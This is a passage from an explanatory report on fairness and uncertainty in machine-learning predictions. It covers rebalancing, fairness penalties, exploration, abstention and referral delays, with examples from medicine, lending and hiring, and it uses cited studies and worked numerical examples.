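On the skin images, neither the original accuracy gap of 1.9 percentage points between age groups nor the gap of 0.6 after balancing is clearly different from zero. With 1,985 test images in each age group, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy is about 2.6 points. Between women and men, the baseline had no accuracy gap, and balancing produced one of 0.6 points.

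Balancing also reduced the training set from 18,850 images to 8,332, so the experiment can't separate the effect of equal groups from that of less data. Training images of squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, fell from 522 to 104. The accuracy gap between the age groups for this cancer fell from 29 points to 4, but accuracy itself fell from 83% to 17% for older patients and from 54% to 21% for younger ones. Each group had only 24 test images of this cancer, but the 66-point drop for older patients is too large to be chance.

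The balanced training set also had a different mix of diseases. Melanomas made up 11% of younger patients' images in the ordinary training set, but 28% in both the balanced training set and the test set. This match gave the balanced network an advantage in the test. In a clinic where 11% of younger patients' lesions were melanomas, the same network would probably overstate their risk of melanoma. The clinic could correct this by recalibrating the network on its own patients.

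Scarcity can't explain the original gap either, because the baseline was less accurate for younger patients even though they made up 57% of the skin images. None of the three tasks compared racial groups, so the study provides little direct evidence about how a fairness method affects a small racial minority.

### More recent tests

Outside medicine, *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) tested similar methods on models trained to recognise abusive online comments. Reweighting the training data reduced one kind of ranking error for comments about all eight identity groups studied. But it roughly tripled the difference in calibration error between comments about particular groups and other comments. The difference reached about 0.23 for comments about Black people and for comments about White people. GroupDRO removed the difference by making the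 model badly calibrated for all comments, with ten times the overall calibration error of ordinary training.

Results on chest X-rays vary, but they concern performance rather than confidence. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a fairness method roughly halved the differences in sensitivity and specificity between White, Asian and Black women in a network's detection of fluid around the lungs. In *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), balanced sampling hardly changed the gaps in a measure of how well the network ranked patients. The typical gap fell from 0.052 to 0.049 between age groups and from 0.031 to 0.030 between the sexes. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that resampling and GroupDRO could help or harm the worst-served group, depending on how developers defined the groups during training.

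### Fairness penalties and narrow intervals

Some developers add a penalty during training that discourages a model from relying on a sensitive characteristic such as race. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, warn that this can make confidence intervals artificially narrow. When an analyst refits the model to bootstrap samples, the penalty pulls each estimate of the characteristic's effect towards zero, so the estimates vary less.

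In the hospital with 20 minority patients, the complication rate was 20 percentage points higher in the minority than in the majority, with a 95% interval from −2 to 42 points. If a fairness penalty halves every estimate of this difference, the result is 10 points, with an interval from −1 to 21. The interval is half as wide, although the hospital has learned nothing new about the minority. Partial pooling that gave the minority's data a weight of 50% would also estimate 10 points, but its interval would be wider, from about −5 to 25, because it allows for a larger true difference between the groups.

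This false confidence comes from the method. Panero and colleagues describe a partial remedy, the double bootstrap, which draws further samples from each bootstrap sample to estimate the bias and adjust the interval.

They also want developers to report the uncertainty of fairness measures themselves. If the hospital's model missed 3 of the 8 minority patients who had complications, the miss rate would be 38%, with an interval from about 14% to 69%. A developer who adjusted the model until this rate matched the majority's might only be correcting a difference that arose by chance.

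### Equalizing only the errors that more knowledge could prevent

In *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) propose that fairness methods equalize only errors due to epistemic uncertainty and ignore those due to aleatoric uncertainty. This is appealing because aleatoric errors differ between groups even when a model estimates everyone's true risk correctly, as in the scan example.

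To find epistemic errors, the method trains many models whose accuracy is within about one percentage point of the best. If these models disagree about a person, the case counts as ambiguous. For each decision, the method picks one of the models at random, with probabilities chosen to equalize the groups' error rates among the ambiguous cases. If the models agree about a person, the decision stays the same as before.

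The table shows the results on COMPAS. Positive gaps mean more false alarms for Black defendants, and negative gaps mean more for White defendants.

| Model | False alarm gap, everyone (points) | False alarm gap, ambiguous cases (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 19 | 11 | 66% |
| Ordinary fairness method | −2 | −34 | 66% |
| Equalizing ambiguous cases only | 14 | 1 | 66% |

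The ordinary method nearly equalized the totals, but only because a large gap against White defendants in the ambiguous cases offset a gap against Black defendants in the clear ones. Ali and colleagues' method nearly removed the gap among ambiguous cases but left most of the total gap. On data about police searches, the ordinary method lowered accuracy from 75% to 65% when it equalized false alarms, while theirs lowered it only to 73%.

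The method's results depend heavily on which cases it treats as ambiguous. On COMPAS, a quick search for competing models marked 12% of people as ambiguous, and a more thorough search marked 50%. With the quick search, the total false alarm gap didn't shrink.

Agreement between models also doesn't prove that an error is aleatoric. Ali and colleagues assume that the models are flexible enough to learn the true pattern, but models can agree because they all lack the same data, as can happen with the networks in a deep ensemble. The method would then treat the error as unavoidable, and could overlook the patients about whom the hospital knows least. A hospital would also need a good reason to choose between models at random for an ambiguous patient when it could order another test.

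### Better information for one group

Lazar Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, argues that when a lender knows little about applicants, its scores stay close to the average for people with similar finances. If one group is less likely to repay on average, even its reliable members tend to get lower scores. The proposed remedy, called "affirmative information", is to collect more informative data about the disadvantaged group.

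In the paper's model, an applicant with true ability a has an expected score of

(1 − γ) × group average + γ × a

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the lender's data capture. Take two applicants with an ability of 1, one from a group with an average of 0 and one from a group with an average of −1. If γ is 0.5 for both groups, their expected scores are 0.5 and 0. If better data raise γ to 0.8 for the second group, its applicant's expected score rises to 0.6. Removing data to make the lender "blind" can lower γ and widen the gap.

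Lazar Reich proves that when one group has a lower average than another, its qualified members can be accepted at least as often as the other group's only if one of two conditions holds. Either the lower-average group makes up a larger share of those accepted than of those qualified, as affirmative action can achieve, or the predictions are more accurate for it than for the other group.

The same strategy would help Group A in the scan example, and it would ease the conflict without removing it. Suppose a new blood test lets the model divide Group A into 200 people with a risk of 80% and 800 with a risk of 5%. The model is still calibrated, but it now misses 20% of Group A's ill people instead of 40%, and false alarms fall from 10% to 5%. Nobody in Group B is worse off. The gap in misses between the groups narrows from 30 points to 10, but the gap in false alarms widens from 30 to 35.

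Lazar Reich tested the idea with an American household survey, predicting who would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93% of people with education beyond high school paid them, compared with 89% of the others. The original scores used only assets, debt and monthly income. The new scores for the less educated group also used many other variables, such as family structure and whether the household had enough food.

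In a simulation where the lender adjusted its cutoffs to maximise profit, affirmative action somewhat increased the number of reliable borrowers accepted from the less educated group but reduced the number from the more educated group. Affirmative information usually raised the less educated group's acceptance rate by more than affirmative action did, and barely affected the more educated group. Accuracy improved only slightly, with the average squared error falling from 0.098 to 0.092. Predicting an 89% chance of repayment for everyone in the less educated group would also produce an error of about 0.098, so the original scores barely distinguished between those borrowers.

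The strategy works less well when the threshold is lenient, as it often is in medical screening. About 7% of feverish children under two in emergency departments have a urinary tract infection, and UTICalc recommends a catheter when the risk is above 2%. A model that had no information about individual children would assign each of them a 7% risk, recommend a catheter for all of them and miss no infections. With better information, it would spare many healthy children the procedure but miss a few infected ones. If the model had better information about only one group, that group's detection rate would fall below the other's, even though most of its children might be better off.

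The experiment also doesn't show what would happen with a small minority. The less educated group made up 45% of the survey, and predictions for it improved because the model used more facts about each person, not because it had more people to learn from. A hospital with 20 minority patients couldn't reliably learn the effects of a dozen new measurements in that group without also recruiting more minority patients.

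## What should happen to people whose predictions are uncertain?

A hospital that can't quickly get better data on a small group still has to decide how to treat patients in that group. Even if it states its uncertainty honestly, the effect on these patients depends on the rule that turns predictions into decisions. For example, Anna and Beth each have an estimated 20% risk of heart disease, with an interval of 19% to 21% for Anna and 8% to 42% for Beth.

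| Rule | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Give a drug only if the lower end of the interval is above 15% | Gets the drug | Doesn't get it |
| Give a drug if the estimate is above 15% | Gets the drug | Gets the drug |
| Offer another test if the upper end is above 25% | No test | Gets the test |

Because Beth's interval is wide, she doesn't get the drug at a hospital that treats only when it is sure, but she gets extra attention at a hospital that looks for patients who might be at high risk.

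### A lender that avoids uncertainty

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) named the harm that cautious rules can do "uncertainty bias". It arises when predictions about a group's members are less certain because the group is underrepresented, and the decision-maker prefers predictions with narrower intervals.

They illustrated it with a simulated lender that has the records of 500 borrowers, some white and some non-white. Every borrower has a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. The lender fits a logistic regression and makes a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the applicant's probability of repaying is above 90%. White applicants always get loans, but the lender refuses all non-white applicants whenever non-white borrowers make up less than 30% of the records.

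The variance formula for logistic regression gives the same result. The table shows the interval for a minority applicant if exactly 95% of the minority borrowers in the records repaid.

| Minority records out of 500 | 95% interval for repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76% to 99% | Refuse |
| 50 | 84% to 99% | Refuse |
| 100 | 89% to 98% | Refuse |
| 150 | 90.1% to 97.5% | Lend |
| 250 | 91% to 97% | Lend |

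The lender needs about 145 minority records, which is 29% of 500. With 5,000 records, the same 145 would be 2.9%, so the 30% limit comes from the small dataset. A lender could also collect more minority records than a random sample would contain. Goodman and Flaxman note that public health researchers sometimes do this.

The rule hurts the lender as well. If loans break even at a repayment rate of 90%, each default costs as much as nine repaid loans earn. Lending to 100 minority applicants would bring 95 repaid loans and 5 defaults, for a net profit equal to that from 50 repaid loans. The lender might object that all these loans will lose money together if the single estimate for the group is wrong. That risk is a reason to start with a few loans rather than refuse every applicant in the group.

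A lender that makes no loans to a group never learns whether its members repay. Suppose the lender starts with 50 minority records and makes 500 new loans, all to white applicants. The minority's share of the records falls from 10% to 5%, and the interval for the minority stays at 84% to 99%. Goodman and Flaxman warn that a small initial bias can grow this way when a system keeps gathering examples from the group it already has the most data on.

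### Choosing uncertain cases in order to learn

Some decision rules favor uncertain cases because the decision-maker learns something from each one. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) applied such a rule to 88,666 job applications at a large American company, which rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés.

They compared two models. The standard one ranks applicants by the estimated chance that an interview will lead to a hire. The exploring one ranks them by the upper end of an interval around that estimate. Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 20%, with an interval of 18% to 22%, and another has a chance of 15%, with an interval of 5% to 35%. The standard model would choose the first applicant and the exploring model the second. After each interview, the model adds the result to its data. If applicants like the second one do badly,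 the upper end of their interval falls and the model stops choosing them.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Interviews that lead to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The exploring model led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard one, but it still did much better than the recruiters. When it had no data on race, ethnicity or gender, it also chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

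Li and colleagues evaluated both models on past records, and the company never used either one to choose applicants. The records show hiring results only for people whom recruiters had interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated the other results from interviewed applicants with similar résumés, but these estimates are least reliable for the unusual applicants whom an exploring model ranks highly. Another check, which relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to stricter or more lenient screeners, gave similar results. Among borderline applicants, for whom getting an interview depended on the screener, those whom the exploring model ranked highly had better hiring results and were more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

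This kind of exploration is harder to justify with patients. An interview takes a few hours of the company's staff time and gives the applicant an opportunity. When a doctor gives a drug in order to learn, the patient bears the side effects, and much of the benefit goes to later patients.

Suppose a drug is worth giving to patients whose risk is above 15%, and 1,000 patients of a rare type have an estimated risk of 8%, with an interval of 2% to 30%. A hospital that used the upper end of the interval would treat them all. If 8% is correct, the harm would exceed the benefit by the equivalent of about 82 successful treatments. The hospital might not learn the patients' risk, because the drug changes the outcome. If few fell ill, either their risk was low or the drug worked. A randomised trial could show which, but patients would have to agree to take part.

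Exploring with tests is easier to defend because the result can help the person tested. In 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta) describes two goals, to find as many infected travellers as possible and to estimate infection rates reliably. Eva therefore also selected some travellers it had little data about. According to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have.

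Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017) point out in *Interpretable Active Learning* that groups with uncertain predictions may face extra scrutiny, for example from the police, if a system seeks out more data on them. They trained a model on 400 people arrested in Florida to predict who would be rearrested, then let it select more records, choosing those it was least certain about. After 2,000 more records, most of the difference in certainty between White and Hispanic people had disappeared, but the model was still much less certain about Black people.

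Black people were the largest group in that dataset, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the result. The model's certainty was how far its prediction was from 50%, which also reflects aleatoric uncertainty. A hospital that explores should therefore look for epistemic uncertainty. Otherwise, it could keep testing the same patients without learning much.

### Withholding uncertain predictions

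Letting the model abstain, and leaving uncertain cases to a doctor or another test, seems to avoid both refusing people and experimenting on them. If the model is right more often when it is confident, the predictions it still makes will be more accurate on average.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested how this affects different groups. They used five datasets in which networks tend to learn misleading shortcuts: photographs of faces, photographs of birds, online comments, pairs of sentences and 156,848 chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for tubes and other devices instead of fluid. Such a network fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who are also the most likely to be undiagnosed.

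The researchers trained ordinary networks and measured confidence by the output probability. They then withheld more and more of the least confident predictions and calculated each group's accuracy on the rest. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The results for the worst-served group were much less encouraging:

- On the sentence pairs, withholding half of all predictions raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
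- On the birds, comments and X-rays, its accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On the faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour, its accuracy fell as the network withheld more predictions.

Confident errors explain how accuracy can fall. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 X-rays.

| | Confident and right | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong | Confident and wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after withholding unsure predictions |
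|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid but no tube | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 700 | 110 | 60 | 30 | 90% | 96% |
| All patients | 710 | 140 | 80 | 70 | 85% | 91% |

A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would think that abstention made its model safer. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric patterns of confidence, abstention lowers accuracy in any group where the model was already wrong more than half the time and raises it in the others.

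Withholding uncertain predictions can widen the gap between groups even when it lowers every group's error rate. Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of one group and 5% of another, and half of the predictions it withholds would have been wrong. If it withholds 8% in each group, the error rates among the remaining predictions fall to 17.4% and 1.1%, so the gap grows from 15 percentage points to 16.3. If it instead withholds 32% in the worse-served group, that group's error rate falls to 5.9% and the gap shrinks to 4.8 points, but nearly a third of the group get no prediction. A proof by Jones and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. If one group has four times the error rate of the others, abstention can match a rule that ignores group membership only if the first withheld predictions fall on that group at least four times as often.

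Abstention worked better when the networks were about equally accurate for all groups before withholding any predictions. Jones and colleagues did this with GroupDRO, the reweighting method that Mehta and colleagues tested. Accuracy for the worst-served group then rose steadily as the network withheld more predictions. GroupDRO had also made the groups' patterns of confidence more similar, so the worst-served group no longer had unusually many confident errors. However, the method needs group labels during training, and the gap still grew slightly on Mehta and colleagues' skin images.

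The study's groups were combinations of the correct answer and a misleading feature, so the results don't show how abstention affects ethnic minorities. The study also measured only accuracy and did not examine how an abstention might harm the person concerned.

Later work has tried to make abstention fairer. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), a model that predicted people's incomes performed better when it withheld uncertain predictions. But the share of high earners it missed differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups, with the largest gap between White men and Black women. Withholding the predictions most likely to be unfair reduced the largest gap to 20 points.

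*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that abstaining when confidence is low affects small groups most. Its method makes a prediction for a small group that is consistent with the larger groups it belongs to, and abstains only if the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. Members of small groups would get predictions more often. But if a small group differs from the larger ones and has too few records to show it, the predictions for its members could be as falsely confident as those of a model that ignores the group.

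### Is a warning better than silence?

When developers assess abstention, they often assume that doctors who get no prediction will decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. This condition can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Each clinician assessed three cases alone and then six with a model. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the model's wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you".

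| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| A wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Perhaps clinicians took the lack of a prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all confirmed that it didn't mean this. Experience may help, since missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used a decision support tool at work, compared with 13 points among those who never had.

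The study used written cases and didn't compare groups of patients. But if the effect is the same for everyone, it will do the most harm to the groups for which a model abstains most often. Suppose a model abstains on 40% of predictions for a small group and 10% for the majority. If missed treatments rise by 11 points when it abstains, there would be about 4.4 more missed treatments for every 100 needed in the small group, and 1.1 more in the majority.

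A hospital could instead show every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "selective friction" and compares it with abstention under the UK's Equality Act 2010. It discusses lending and predictions of reoffending, but the Act also covers health care.

Sargeant and colleagues consider two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and an organisation generally can't justify it. They think neither abstention nor warnings would usually count as direct discrimination, because a model's uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership.

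Indirect discrimination is more likely. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An uncertainty threshold applies to everyone, but if a lender's model abstains more often for a minority, its members wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. The lender could say that it wants to avoid mistakes, but it would have to show that abstention prevents them and that no less harmful method would work. Such methods might include recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, or using warnings.

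Sargeant and colleagues conclude that warnings are easier to defend, because everyone goes through the same process and the decision-maker keeps the information in the prediction. But warnings could be unlawful if they lead people to override favourable predictions more often for one group. They cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that most human overrides of an algorithm were no better than chance or favoured people who were already better off. Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether warnings improve decisions.

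Public bodies, including National Health Service hospitals, have a further duty to consider how their actions affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. By the same reasoning, a hospital that buys a model without asking how well calibrated it is for each group could be breaking the law.

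The legal comparison may give a different result in medicine. A borrower gains little from a slower decision, but a patient whose case goes to a specialist may get better care than one whose doctor follows the model. Whether the model's abstention disadvantages the patient depends on how good the specialist is and how soon the patient can see her.

Who gets a warning also depends on how uncertainty is measured. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, which is highest for a prediction of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Anna and Beth both have a predicted risk of 20%, which has an entropy of 0.72, so a warning based on entropy would go to both of them or neither. A warning based on the width of the interval would go only to Beth, and her doctor could learn from it that few women like her were in the data.

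Sargeant and colleagues assume that the stated uncertainty is honest, but an institution could overstate it as cover for refusing a group.

### What can the next person or test do better?

Passing an uncertain case to a doctor may not help if the doctor also has little experience with similar patients. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Dermatologists included the right disease among their first three suggestions 38% of the time, and primary care doctors 19% of the time. Both were about four percentage points less accurate for dark skin. Among primary care doctors who saw mostly or only White patients, the gap was seven points.

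The doctors may have had too little experience with dark skin, just as many models are trained on too few examples of it. Suggestions from a network that was about equally accurate for all skin tones made both kinds of doctor more accurate, but widened the gap between skin tones for primary care doctors. Referring uncertain predictions to a doctor could mean that a patient with dark skin is passed from a model trained on few similar patients to a doctor who has also seen few.

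A biopsy gives the doctor new information only if she orders one. The study included cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like eczema. When patients had dark skin, dermatologists recommended biopsies less often for this lymphoma and more often for eczema. A clinic could rely less on the doctor's first judgement by having a rule that some uncertain predictions lead directly to a test.

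In ordinary practice, some programs that screen for diabetic eye disease abstain when a photograph of the retina is too unclear to grade. According to the review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable in several studies. In another study, the program rejected 36% of images but an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%, so a person could have read more than half of the images the program rejected.

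These refusals are more common for some groups than others. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* found that people with ungradable images were older, lived in more deprived areas and were more often non-White than people with gradable ones. Cataracts and small pupils can make images unclear, so a program may often abstain for a group even if its training data included many similar people.

### What delay costs

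A referral is useful only if the patient gets an appointment and attends it. *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging* followed 2,251 patients after eye screening, most of them Hispanic or Black. Only 35% attended a follow-up appointment within a year, and the average time between screening and follow-up was 345 days. These figures include patients with healthy eyes, for whom a delay mattered less, but a patient without a clear result doesn't know whether waiting is safe.

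Some patients may not understand that they need another examination. In *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia*, some patients with ungradable images apparently saw only the word "ungradable" in their online records. Guidelines recommend referring such patients to an eye specialist, but some doctors repeated the photograph instead.

Getting results faster seems to make patients more likely to attend follow-up care. The ACCESS trial gave some young people with diabetes an automated eye examination during an ordinary clinic visit, and gave others a conventional referral and education about why the examination mattered. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that 64% of those with an abnormal automated result saw an eye specialist, compared with 22% in the referral group. The trial's own report, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening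 and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, describes the participants as racially and ethnically diverse. In Rwanda, giving patients immediate results raised attendance after referral from 39.6% to 51.5%.

When a program abstains, the patient loses this advantage. Suppose it abstains for 30% of a minority and 10% of the majority, and half of the patients it refers in each group never attend. Then 15% of the minority and 5% of the majority get no answer. A clinic could narrow that gap without changing the model by having someone read the unclear images, or repeat the test, before the patient goes home.

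### What a clinic would have to measure

To judge how abstention or warnings affect patients, a clinic would need to know, for each group, how often the model abstains or gives a warning, how long patients then wait, and what happens to them after referral. The accuracy of the predictions the model does make doesn't measure these effects.

Developers can report abstention rates before anyone uses a model. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study of models that predict whether schoolchildren will answer questions correctly, reported these rates by gender and age. The models abstained on 19% to 22% of predictions for every gender, but on 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. Such reports are less common in medicine. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that existing fairness benchmarks for medical images don't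 test what happens when a model defers to a person.

Data on waiting times and outcomes exist only in the records of clinics that use a model. The table shows what one clinic might find in a year.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,000 | 200 |
| Referred because the prediction was uncertain | 500 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| Saw a specialist within three months | 400 of 500 (80%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
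| Had the disease, among those seen | 100 | 10 |
| Specialist missed the disease at first | 10 of 100 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

The difference in waiting times is clear even with only 60 minority patients, since the 95% interval for their 50% rate is 38% to 62%. The clinic could act on this now, for example by reserving appointments. But the interval for the 20% rate of missed diagnoses is 6% to 51%, so the clinic can't tell whether specialists do worse for the minority. To find out, it would need several more years of data or records from other clinics.

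The clinic would also have to examine some patients whom the model classified as healthy with high confidence. Otherwise it would never find patients like those with fluid but no chest tube, because nobody refers patients with high-confidence healthy predictions.
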